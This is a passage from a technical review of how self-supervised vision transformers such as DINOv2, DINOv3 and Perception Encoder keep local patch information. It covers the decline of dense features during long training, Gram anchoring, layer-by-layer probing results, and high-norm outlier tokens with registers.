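The training data alone can change segmentation scores by almost as much as the patch loss. When Oquab and colleagues trained a ViT-g on different collections for the same number of steps, it scored 46.6 on ADE20K with ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images. It scored 47.7 with their own curated collection and 48.5 with random images from the web. But the random images made classification much worse. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, was 59.4%, compared with 73.9% for the curated collection. Random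 web images may contain more scenes and clutter than curated collections like ImageNet, which favor pictures of clear single objects. That would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test it.

DINOv2's training also ends with a short phase at a higher resolution, 518 by 518 pixels, because small objects disappear at low resolution. Ten further changes, including larger batches, smaller patches and a different MLP, raised nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 82.0%. Oquab and colleagues report only classification scores for these changes, so the effect on patch tokens is unknown.

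The effect of training length is harder to separate from that of other factors. The small DINO models trained for 800 passes over ImageNet, or about a billion images, while the main DINOv3 run processed about four billion in a million steps of 4,096 images each. Depending on the dataset, longer training can mean more repetition or more new images. It can also harm dense features, so two models with the same objective may differ in locality because one trained for longer.

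Differences between the released DINO and DINOv2 checkpoints therefore can't be attributed to their objectives alone. This matters especially for DINOv2, because its larger models have high-norm outlier tokens that interfere with some tests of their patch features. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO at discovering objects without labels, and attribute this partly to such artifacts.

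### Dense features decline in long training

Siméoni and colleagues wanted to scale DINOv2's method to 6.7 billion parameters and train for as long as performance improved. They replaced the usual schedules, which require choosing the length of training in advance, with constant settings. During training, they tested a linear classifier on [CLS] and a linear segmentation layer on the patch tokens.

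For both a ViT-g and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, ImageNet accuracy kept rising during training, but segmentation on PASCAL VOC peaked at around 200,000 steps and then fell. The larger model's segmentation scores ended up below its early ones. Maps of the cosine similarity between one patch and all others deteriorated too. At 200,000 steps, the patches with high similarity formed a smooth region around the object, but by 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches also had high similarity.

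The cosine similarity between [CLS] and the patch tokens also increased, and segmentation was best when this similarity was low. Siméoni and colleagues take the increase as a sign that patch features are becoming less local. The patch norms stayed stable because the model had register tokens, so the decline in segmentation is a different problem from high-norm outliers.

Patch tokens can become more similar to [CLS] without losing local content, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves their differences intact, as with collapsed attention. But a linear segmentation layer can compensate for an offset that is the same in every image, so the fall in its score suggests either that the offset varies between images or that the tokens have lost local distinctions.

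The problem also occurs in smaller models and with recipes other than DINOv2's. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked sixteen self-supervised methods during training and found that segmentation performance declined for every one, including methods with losses on patches. To check whether the features had only become too specialized to ImageNet, they also both trained and tested DINO on COCO. The final checkpoint was still 4.0 mIoU below the best one. Siméoni and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the problem to models larger than ViT-L. The two findings are compatible if small models also decline, but less severely or after a different amount of training.

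To find the cause, Dai and colleagues group patch tokens from many images into clusters and compute

$$\mathrm{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}$$

$M_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from a token to the nearest center of another cluster, and $M_{\text{intra}}$ is the average radius of the clusters. $M_{\text{dim}}$ is the effective rank, which measures how many directions the tokens vary along. It is 4 if four directions have equal singular values and the rest are zero, and 1 if all the variation is along one direction. The constant $\lambda$ puts the terms on a common scale.

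The effective rank collapsed in MoCo v3, while the clusters in DINO became harder to separate. The DINO result fits the drift toward [CLS] quite well. If the grass tokens in a dog photograph move toward the dog summary and those in a cow photograph move toward the cow summary, the two sets move apart. The grass tokens then form a wider cluster that is harder to separate from others, even though the tokens within each photograph have become more alike.

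One remedy is to stop training earlier or keep an earlier checkpoint. Choosing checkpoints by DSE, which needs no labels, improved segmentation by an average of 3.0 mIoU compared with using the final checkpoints. However, an earlier model has had less time to improve at classification.

### Gram anchoring

DINOv3 keeps training and uses an earlier checkpoint as a reference for the relations between patches. Let $\mathbf{X}_S$ hold the student's patch tokens for one image, one per row and each scaled to length one. Let $\mathbf{X}_G$ hold those of the earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The product $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$, known as a Gram matrix, then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices:

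$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert \mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top - \mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

A training image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches, so there are 65,536 entries to compare in the matrix, which doesn't include the [CLS] token.

Siméoni and colleagues first train for a million steps with the DINO, iBOT and KoLeo losses. They then begin a refinement phase that adds Gram anchoring on the large crops and minimizes a weighted sum of all four losses.

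The first Gram teacher is an early version of the moving-average teacher, for example from step 200,000. Every 10,000 steps, the current moving-average teacher replaces it. By the first replacement, the refinement has already repaired much of the damage, so the Gram teacher can be updated along with the model instead of staying fixed at the early checkpoint.

In an improved version, the Gram teacher receives the image at twice the width and height. It produces four patch tokens for the area that one student token covers, and interpolation shrinks this finer grid to the student's size. The resulting similarities are smoother and follow objects more closely.

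### Three patches and a rotation

The loss constrains how patches relate to one another, but not what their vectors are. Take three patches whose vectors in the Gram teacher are

$$\mathbf{a}=(1,0),\qquad \mathbf{b}=(0.8,\,0.6),\qquad \mathbf{c}=(0,1)$$

Their similarities are $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}=0.8$, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}=0$ and $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{c}=0.6$. Now rotate all three by 90 degrees, which turns $(x,y)$ into $(-y,x)$:

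$$\mathbf{a}'=(0,1),\qquad \mathbf{b}'=(-0.6,\,0.8),\qquad \mathbf{c}'=(-1,0)$$

Each vector is now at a right angle to its old value, but the similarities are still 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Both sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0\\0.8&1&0.6\\0&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A student with the rotated vectors would therefore have a Gram loss of zero. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If $\mathbf{X}_S=\mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{R}$ for a rotation $\mathbf{R}$, then $\mathbf{X}_S\mathbf{X}_S^\top=\mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{X}_G^\top=\mathbf{X}_G\mathbf{X}_G^\top$, because $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^\top$ is the identity matrix.

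The freedom to rotate is deliberate, since it lets the features keep improving under the other losses. Drift toward a common summary, however, is not free. Add $(1,1)$ to each of the three original vectors, as if the same image-level content had entered every patch, and scale them back to length one. The similarities rise to about 0.97, 0.80 and 0.93. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is

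$$2\left[(0.97-0.8)^2+(0.80-0)^2+(0.93-0.6)^2\right]\approx 1.55$$

Gram anchoring thus opposes the kind of change that accompanies the decline in segmentation, although it never refers to [CLS].

The Gram loss also has limits for anyone who inspects single patches. It compares patches only within one image, so even a different rotation for each image would go unpenalized. Only the other losses keep a direction that represents "fur" in one photograph from representing something else in the next. The Gram loss also can't supply distinctions that the Gram teacher lacks. If the teacher gives the same vector to two patches of brickwork with different patterns, the loss pushes the student to make them identical too. A good match to the Gram teacher shows that the regions of an image relate to each other as they did in the early checkpoint, but not that each token describes its region in detail.

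### The measured effect

Siméoni and colleagues compared the unrefined model with versions refined using different Gram teachers. They measured the depth error on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes.

| Gram teacher | Input size for Gram teacher | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000 | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
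| Step 200,000 | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000 | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Gram anchoring raised segmentation by 3.3 points at normal resolution and by 5.4 points at double resolution, and lowered classification by about 0.2 points. The Gram loss was added after a million training steps, and much of the improvement on dense tasks appeared within the next 10,000. Such a quick recovery suggests that the local information was still in the network after long training, either in earlier layers or in a less accessible form. As with CLIPSelf, further training can't settle this, because the student could have relearned the information from the pixels, and here the Gram teacher also provides information about which patches belong together.

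A Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results than the early ones, so the benefit depends on the early checkpoints' better patch relations and not just on holding similarities steady. Doubling the resolution added another 2.1 points by giving the student a more detailed reference than any checkpoint produces at normal resolution.

Once Gram anchoring began, the iBOT loss fell faster, while the DINO loss barely changed. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that Gram anchoring and the iBOT loss affect the features in a similar way, and that the image-level loss comes to dominate as training goes on. The faster fall in the iBOT loss also suggests that patch tokens don't drift toward the summary only because image-level content is easy to predict at masked positions. If they did, removing the drift should have made the iBOT loss harder to reduce.

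When Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models for a million steps with the finished DINOv3 as a fixed teacher, the patch features stayed consistent without Gram anchoring. This would make sense if the decline in patch consistency needs a feedback loop, in which a less local student produces a less local teacher. But these students were also much smaller, and their teacher had already been repaired with Gram anchoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the teacher constant.

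DINOv3 has about six times the parameters and twelve times the training images of DINOv2, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*. Before Gram anchoring, it scored 50.3 on ADE20K, barely above DINOv2's 49.5, while the finished model scored 55.9. Web-DINO, another 7-billion-parameter model from the same family of methods, scored 42.7. For dense features at this scale, the refinement phase seems to have helped more than the extra size and data, although the larger model might have done better if its first phase had ended earlier.

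DINOv3 also does best at finding the same point on an object in two pictures. For different views of one object, it found 64.4% of the matching points, compared with 60.1% for DINOv2 and 55.0% for Web-DINO. For different objects of the same kind, the figures were 58.7%, 56.1% and 32.2%. Because these tests compare patch tokens directly, without a trained layer, they are somewhat better evidence of locality than segmentation. But the correct token only has to match better than the others, so it can still contain a lot of information about the whole image.

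### Work on DINOv3 and its recipe in 2026

The journal version of *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026), published in April, still uses Gram anchoring to counter the problems of long training. Other researchers in 2026 have tried changing the architecture or correcting the features after training.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* that part of the conflict arises because [CLS] and patch tokens pass through the same weights despite their different roles. They trained a ViT-L with DINOv2's method and gave the two token types separate normalization layers, which increased the parameter count by only 0.05%. Average segmentation rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU and average depth error fell from 1.232 to 1.178, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 85.1%. Separating some of the query, key and value projections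 as well brought the segmentation gain to about two points, with 8% more parameters. The losses and data were the same in these comparisons, so the quality of patch tokens depends on the architecture as well as the objective.

DINOv3's patch tokens also encode their position in the grid, which interferes with comparisons between images. Cuttano and colleagues found that patches at the same coordinates in different images can match even when their content differs. Their correction uses images without meaningful content to estimate the directions that encode position, then removes those directions from all tokens. This alone improved the matching of points between objects by 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite images, uses the same correction.

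DINOv3's training already randomly rescaled the patch coordinates to counter such artifacts. Gram anchoring is unlikely to remove the remaining artifacts, because it compares patches only within an image. If the Gram teacher's similarities already reflect position, the loss preserves that pattern. A search system may therefore match patches from the top left corners of different photographs because of their position, even if the similarity map within each photograph follows its objects well.

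## Local and global information at different depths

Most of the scores compared so far come from the last layer, because that is where users normally take features. But the best features for describing a patch may come from an earlier layer. The best layer depends on the objective, the task and any head or decoder between the network and its loss. Two models can therefore differ greatly at the last layer but much less a few layers earlier.

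### Six objectives, layer by layer

Walmer and colleagues made the broadest early comparison of layers. They tested six public ViT-B/16 models with 12 layers each, namely CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT and a model trained on class labels. An appendix extends most tests to 20 models of various sizes and patch widths. Only the supervised models were trained on ImageNet's labels, which gives them an advantage in tests on ImageNet.

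In all six models, many heads in the first layers attend across the image, and the average attention distance then falls around layers 3 to 6. In the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, the distance rises again after that, until the last layers contain only global heads. This fits the collapsed attention that Park and colleagues found in contrastive models. MAE and BEiT keep a mixture of local and global heads to the last layer. These patterns changed little with model size or patch width, so the objective seems to matter more here than the architecture.

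In every model, [CLS] attention starts to follow the main object early, and its overlap with the object levels off around layers 3 to 6. In later layers, MoCo, MAE and BEiT have heads that overlap with objects about as well as DINO's, while the overlap drops in the supervised model and CLIP. The overlap is measured for the best head in each layer, chosen using the objects' true outlines, so a user without outlines might not find that head.

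### Offset local heads

To study local attention, Walmer and colleagues shifted each patch's attention map so that the querying patch was at the center, then averaged the maps over all patches and 5,000 images. This is how they found the heads that attend at a fixed offset. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on the patch at offset $\delta$, for example one row up. Its output for patch $i$ is then

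$$\sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_j \approx \mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_{i+\delta}$$

and the residual connection adds this to token $i$ after the usual output projection. The token for a beak can now hold the information that there is an eye directly above it. A head that attends evenly to the whole neighborhood could only register that an eye is nearby. Convolutional networks get this directional comparison for free, because they have a separate weight for each offset.

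All 20 models have offset heads. In supervised and contrastive models they typically occur in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them deeper in the network. Walmer and colleagues suggest that ViTs need these heads, which is plausible, but testing it would require removing them. Anyone inspecting single patches should know that, because of these heads, a token can hold information about other patches even when attention distances are short. Several offset heads in succession can carry content several patches away.

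### Sparse repeating patterns

Object overlap drops in the supervised model and CLIP because, from the middle layers onward, a few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions receive strong attention from [CLS] and from other patches. Within an image, the same patches stand out across heads and layers, but their positions change from image to image. Walmer and colleagues call these sparse repeating patterns.

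Walmer and colleagues suggest that by the late layers, the model has finished analyzing the scene and is computing its final decision. At about this depth in the supervised model and CLIP, but not in DINO or MoCo, the vectors arriving on the residual path become very different from what attention adds to them. Walmer and colleagues also suggest overfitting as a possible cause, because the patterns are weaker in models with 32-pixel patches. They didn't measure token norms, but the favored patches are probably high-norm outliers, since *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that attention artifacts in supervised and CLIP-style models coincide with such tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows these tokens appearing at layer 6 of a CLIP-style model.

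In both the supervised model and CLIP, the features keep improving with depth and classify images best at layer 12, even though the [CLS] attention maps get worse and no longer outline the object at that layer.

### Where each model peaks

Walmer and colleagues next tested what the tokens contain. They averaged the patch tokens inside each object's outline, clustered these averages, and measured how often items in a cluster shared a label. For whole objects, the supervised model and CLIP scored highest by far, followed by DINO and MoCo, with the masked models, MAE and BEiT, well behind. For parts of objects, DINO and MoCo scored higher than CLIP, and the masked models were much closer to the rest. Scores mostly peaked around layers 9 to 11, but earlier for BEiT.

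They also ran tasks that need no further training. In keypoint matching, the model must find a marked point, such as a cat's left ear, on another cat by comparing patch tokens. The best layer is in parentheses.

| Model | ImageNet, nearest neighbors (%) | Object tracking, DAVIS | Keypoint matching, SPair-71k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
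| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

Classification peaks at the last layer for every model except BEiT, while keypoint matching always peaks earlier, from layer 8 for CLIP and BEiT to layer 11 for MAE. A keypoint match counts as correct if its distance from the true keypoint is within 10% of the length of the image's longer side. With a limit of 1%, the best layer moves earlier for four of the six models, for example from 9 to 6 for DINO. But all scores at that limit are below 1%, so the exact layers are uncertain.

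Two features of the tests make it hard to conclude that local information comes first and global information last. The classification test uses [CLS], which gathers most of its information in late layers, while the other two use patch tokens, so the columns differ in token type as well as in task. The tracking test also splits each enlarged image into tiles and runs them through the network separately, so a token can't use context from outside its tile. This may make late layers look more local than they do in normal use.

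### Why the last layers specialize

The last layer before the loss can discard information that the loss doesn't use without increasing it, whereas a middle layer has to keep the information that later layers use. How much this affects the ViT depends on whether training adds more layers between the ViT and the loss.

Projection networks and MAE's decoder are discarded after pretraining. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) report in *Guillotine Regularization* that discarding the projection network can raise ImageNet accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

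BEiT has no separate decoder, so the ViT's own last layers do the decoding. Consistent with this, Walmer and colleagues used CKA to show that BEiT's late layers resemble its early layers more than its middle ones. They attribute this to the late layers recreating the local information that the loss requires. The most abstract features are therefore in the middle layers. Image classification works best with features from layer 8 of 12 in BEiT-B and layer 18 of 24 in BEiT-L.

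A separate decoder doesn't fully prevent this. MAE-B peaks at its last layer, but MAE-L peaks at layer 20 of 24 and MAE-H at layer 23 of 32. The late layers of these two larger models also begin to resemble their early ones. Larger encoders apparently use some of their extra layers for decoding.

A test of the last layer can miss information in earlier layers. BEiT-L, for example, matches 37.5% of keypoints at layer 15, more than any of the other 19 models, including DINO models with patches half as wide.

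### Better features inside the Perception Encoder

Contrastive image-text models can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Perception Encoder* compared Meta's contrastive model PE-core, which has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers, with DINOv2 and with AIMv2, a model trained to generate captions. The researchers froze each network and trained new prediction heads on one layer at a time for tasks such as classification, depth estimation and answering questions about images. For tracking, they compared tokens directly. Every model produced a 32 by 32 grid of tokens.

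The table gives the score at the best layer, with that layer in parentheses, followed by the score at the last layer. PE-spatial is PE-core after further training.

| Model (layers) | Tracking, DAVIS | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L (24) | 39.4 (17), 37.1 | 39.4 (19), 38.3 | 0.366 (19), 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7 (13), 29.3 | 41.6 (20), 31.9 | 0.311 (16), 0.326 |
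| DINOv2 ViT-g (40) | 58.5 (40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37), 48.4 | 0.279 (27), 0.290 |
| PE-core (50) | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |
| PE-spatial (50) | 61.5 (50), 61.5 | 49.3 (49), 48.9 | 0.262 (46), 0.275 |

At the last layer, PE-core trails DINOv2 by 15.7 points in tracking. The gap shrinks to 1.7 points when each model's best layer is used, so almost all of the tracking information is present in PE-core, but in an earlier layer. In depth estimation, DINOv2 has the lower error at the last layer, but PE-core has the lower error when each model's best layer is used. In segmentation, choosing the best layer only narrows the gap from 9.8 to 7.2 points, so PE-core's features do seem weaker for that task, at least with a linear probe.

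In PE-core, each patch attends mostly to its surroundings up to layer 32. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly become global tokens that every other patch attends to. This may explain why tracking, which compares tokens directly, peaks around layer 32 and then gets worse. Depth estimation and segmentation peak several layers later, probably because their trained heads can use the global information or ignore it.

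The training recipe also affects which layer is best. Starting from a standard CLIP recipe for a ViT-L, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time and tested object detection on COCO. Together the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points, but the last layer soon stopped improving. Larger batches and a different optimizer helped the model fit the contrastive loss without improving the features. Adding an attention block that produces the image summary moved the best layer deeper, presumably because the new block did some of the computation specific to the loss.

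Similarly, as models trained with the improved recipe got larger, their best layer kept improving while their last layer stagnated. Researchers who tested only the last layer would have concluded that contrastive models gain little from size.

### Moving the features to the end

Users can take features directly from an intermediate layer, but the best layer differs between tasks. Alignment tuning instead continues training until the last layer has the desired features. In related earlier work on masked models, *MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) attached contrastive losses to several intermediate layers and trained for a few more epochs. A ViT-H trained this way reached 84.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe.

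PE-core has two aligned versions. To make the language version, the researchers removed the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a language model, and trained the encoder and language model on captions and questions about images. The last remaining layer then performed best in every category they tested, including finding the region that a phrase refers to, although the training data contained no examples of that task. *Perception Encoder* attributes that gain entirely to features that PE-core already had. Those features probably account for much of it, but as with CLIPSelf, some of the gain could have come from what the encoder learned during retraining.

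PE-spatial is trained with two teachers. The first is a frozen copy of PE-core. The student's last layer learns to match this teacher's layer 41 while 75% of the image is masked, which retains the semantic content but leaves tracking fairly weak. The second teacher is SAM 2.1, a model that outlines the object at a given point. The researchers query it at 1,024 points on a grid, so each place in the image gets a list of scores, one from each mask. The student learns to reproduce the similarities between places, much as in Gram anchoring. Used alone, SAM improved tracking but made the last layer worse at everything else.

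With both teachers, tracking at the last layer rose from 42.8 to 61.5, higher than at any layer of PE-core. SAM contributed new information about object boundaries, so the gain didn't come only from moving features. PE-spatial also lost some accuracy in depth estimation, with a best error of 0.262 compared with 0.249 at PE-core's layer 39.

### Later comparisons disagree about the last layer

*Layer by Layer* (2025) found that classification accuracy keeps rising until the last layer in supervised ViTs, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. The only exception was AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence. The BEiT result contradicts that of Walmer and colleagues. Different checkpoints could explain the disagreement, since BEiT's developers released versions with and without fine-tuning on labels, and Walmer and colleagues used the ones without.

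*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can move peak accuracy from intermediate layers to the last layer when the new data differ a lot from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily with depth. The main study ran nearly 90,000 linear probes on averaged patch tokens, using 18 classification datasets and 15 models from four families (supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2).

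The benefit of reading from somewhere other than the output depended strongly on the data. For a DINOv2 ViT-L, reading from the best location improved accuracy by 0.1 points on flower photographs and by 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) had attributed worse results in deep layers primarily to a mismatch with the pretraining data. The larger study describes its evidence as observational, because the model families differ in objective, architecture and data at once.

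The best location for a linear probe was the hidden layer of an MLP, inside a block, in 65% of cases. The block's output, which is the usual choice, was best in only 6%. This doesn't prove that the output has lost the information, because the hidden layer is usually several times as wide as the token and so gives the probe more dimensions to use.

Geometric information tends to peak in earlier layers than semantic information. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that in a 24-layer DINOv2 ViT-L, the direction a surface faces was easiest to read at layer 18, scene depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24. In the largest DINOv3 model, Siméoni and colleagues found that depth estimation and tracking peak around layer 32 of 40, though the last layer is only slightly worse, while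 classification and segmentation improve to the end. In a smaller DINOv3 model, *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that scene depth became steadily easier to predict toward the last layer, but it used only 100 images.

Models with different objectives can also peak at similar depths. *Sophon* (2026) tested how well probes could read spatial directions such as left and right. DINOv2 and SigLIP both held this information mainly in layers 11 to 20 and reached about 85% accuracy, like CLIP. The models differed, however, in recognizing that two patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), DINOv2's accuracy on this test began to rise in the middle layers and peaked late, while accuracy for CLIP and a supervised ViT stayed roughly level throughout.

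Models trained with the same objective can still differ in how their performance changes across layers. *Growing to See* (2026) added layers to MAE models during pretraining. A ViT-L trained this way nearly reached its final classification and segmentation scores by layers 16 to 18, whereas a model with a fixed number of layers kept improving substantially in later layers. The difference shrank with longer training.

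### Displaced or missing

A low probe score at the last layer can mean that the information is elsewhere in the network, that the probe can't decode it, or that it is gone. A fair comparison of objectives therefore requires testing every layer of every model. It also requires choosing each model's best layer on separate data, because the highest of 50 noisy scores is biased upward.

The choice of probe can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of layer. Walmer and colleagues used a linear probe to classify ImageNet images from the average of DINO's last-layer patch tokens, and it reached 37.4% accuracy. Using batch normalization to rescale each dimension first raised this to 68.1%. A linear layer could in principle learn the same rescaling, so the lower score reflects poor training of the probe.

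Zhou and colleagues tried to tell the explanations apart with three probes, each using features from four layers together. The first is linear, the second is a small MLP applied to each patch separately, and the third is a larger decoder that combines patches. The scores are the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Model (ViT-L) | Linear | MLP on each patch | Decoder combining patches |
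|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

MAE gains most from the stronger probes, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that MAE spreads geometric information across patches. But a model whose tokens describe only their own patches would give the same result, because a single patch contains few clues to its distance. In that case, DINOv2's high linear score may partly reflect context already in each token, which is a drawback for localized inspection. Most of the gap between the models remains even with the strongest probe. DINOv2's much larger training set may explain this gap, but displacement between the tested layers doesn't.

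Choosing an earlier layer can help. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), layer 10 of a DINOv3 model located product defects better than layer 12. But even if a probe can detect a scratch at layer 32 of PE-core, the remaining 18 layers may not use that information.

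## High-norm outlier tokens and register tokens

In many large vision transformers, a few patch tokens develop far larger norms than the rest partway through the network. These high-norm, or outlier, tokens mostly lie on plain background. By the last layer, they hold little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image, so a token over empty sky may encode the type of airplane elsewhere in the picture. Training the network with registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch, usually removes the outliers from the patch grid. The training objective's role in causing them is less clear, because model size, training data and training length also matter.

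### Outliers in DINOv2

*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), examines why DINOv2 did well at segmentation and depth estimation but poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing an image's patch features. Maps of DINOv2's features showed isolated spots in the background that the original DINO's maps lacked.

The spots were tokens with unusually large norms. In DINOv2's largest model, a ViT-g with 40 layers, most patch tokens had output norms between 0 and 100, while a separate group had norms roughly ten times as high. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it. In an image of 37 by 37 patches, that would be about 32 tokens. They chose the cutoff by hand for this model, and other models need different values.

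The outliers separate from the other tokens around layer 15 and appear only after a third of training. Of six model sizes from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbors right after the patch embedding, before any attention, to find out which patches become outliers. Outliers appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbors. They were also more common near the border, where photographs usually show background. At some grid positions, more than 20% of tokens were outliers.

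Image content only partly determines where outlier tokens appear. In the official DINOv2 model, the positions with many outliers formed vertical stripes. The training code shrank the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without smoothing, which produces a similar pattern in the gradients. Models trained with smoothing had no stripes.

### What the outliers contain

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test for local and global information in individual tokens. For local information, they predicted each token's grid position and the pixels of its patch. For global information, they picked one token at random from each image, either normal or outlier, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from it.

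| Test on DINOv2 ViT-g | Normal tokens | Outlier tokens | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Position, average distance from the true one | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Aircraft types, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species, accuracy (%) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
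| ImageNet classes, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

Pixel reconstruction error is higher for outlier tokens, even though they appear on plain patches that should be easy to reconstruct. The plainness of these patches makes the result stronger.

But the local tests show only that outliers don't hold local information in the form that other tokens do, not that they have lost it. Darcet and colleagues trained one probe for position and one for pixels, and presumably fitted both mostly to normal tokens, which make up nearly 98% of the total. A position probe fitted this way would do badly on an outlier that still encoded its position, but in a different direction or at a different scale.

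In classification, a single outlier token identifies the type of aircraft almost as well as [CLS] does. The choice of outlier matters little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over random choices. Outlier tokens outperform normal tokens most on fine distinctions between similar objects, such as car models. On ImageNet the advantage is only 3.2 points, because normal patches also carry a good deal of information about the image's general category.

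### Storage or bias

Darcet and colleagues propose that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognize redundant tokens and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. A model can use the token for a patch of sky surrounded by more sky this way and lose little information about the image, because the neighboring tokens contain most of the same information.

The probes support the storage part of this hypothesis. They can't show retrieval, because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

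*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found fewer than four activations that were far larger than all others in the next-to-last layer of a CLIP ViT-L and a DINOv2 ViT-L. Their values were nearly the same from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero at the layer where they first appear significantly lowered ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their average values hardly changed it.

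The study then took DINOv2 models with registers and replaced every register's output, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removed all image-specific information from the registers. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in the three smaller ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* concludes that registers act as learned biases, constants that the network adds to its attention computation.

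These results cast doubt on retrieval, at least for ImageNet classification. They don't contradict the probes, because a token can hold class information that the network doesn't need, such as information [CLS] also holds. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) found signs of such an overlap. For classifiers trained on [CLS] and the average patch token of three DINOv2 models, adding the registers to the input changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

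Tasks that depend on patch tokens may be more sensitive. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) also replaced registers with their averages, in the small DINOv2 model. Replacing one of the four registers changed the representation very little, but replacing a second lowered its cosine similarity to the original by about 0.5. Replacing all four had lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in a model of the same size. Cosine similarity may overstate the effect, since a few very large dimensions can dominate it.

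An outlier token over the sky no longer reliably represents the sky, whether it serves as storage or as a constant, so the dispute matters less for localized inspection.

### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to add registers to the input. With four registers $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_4$ and leaving out position embeddings, the input of a ViT-B/16 becomes

$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{r}_1;\ \mathbf{r}_2;\ \mathbf{r}_3;\ \mathbf{r}_4;\ \mathbf{x}^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}^{196}\mathbf{E}]$$

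which has 201 tokens instead of 197. The registers take part in every block like any other token, but their final vectors go unused even in training, so no loss applies to them directly. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

Darcet and colleagues tested the remedy by training three kinds of model with and without registers. DeiT-III is a ViT-B trained on class labels, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP (here also a ViT-B), and the DINOv2 model is a ViT-L. Each cell in the table gives the result without registers, then with them. The last column shows the percentage of images in which LOST found an object.

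| Model | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 | LOST, VOC 2007 (%) |
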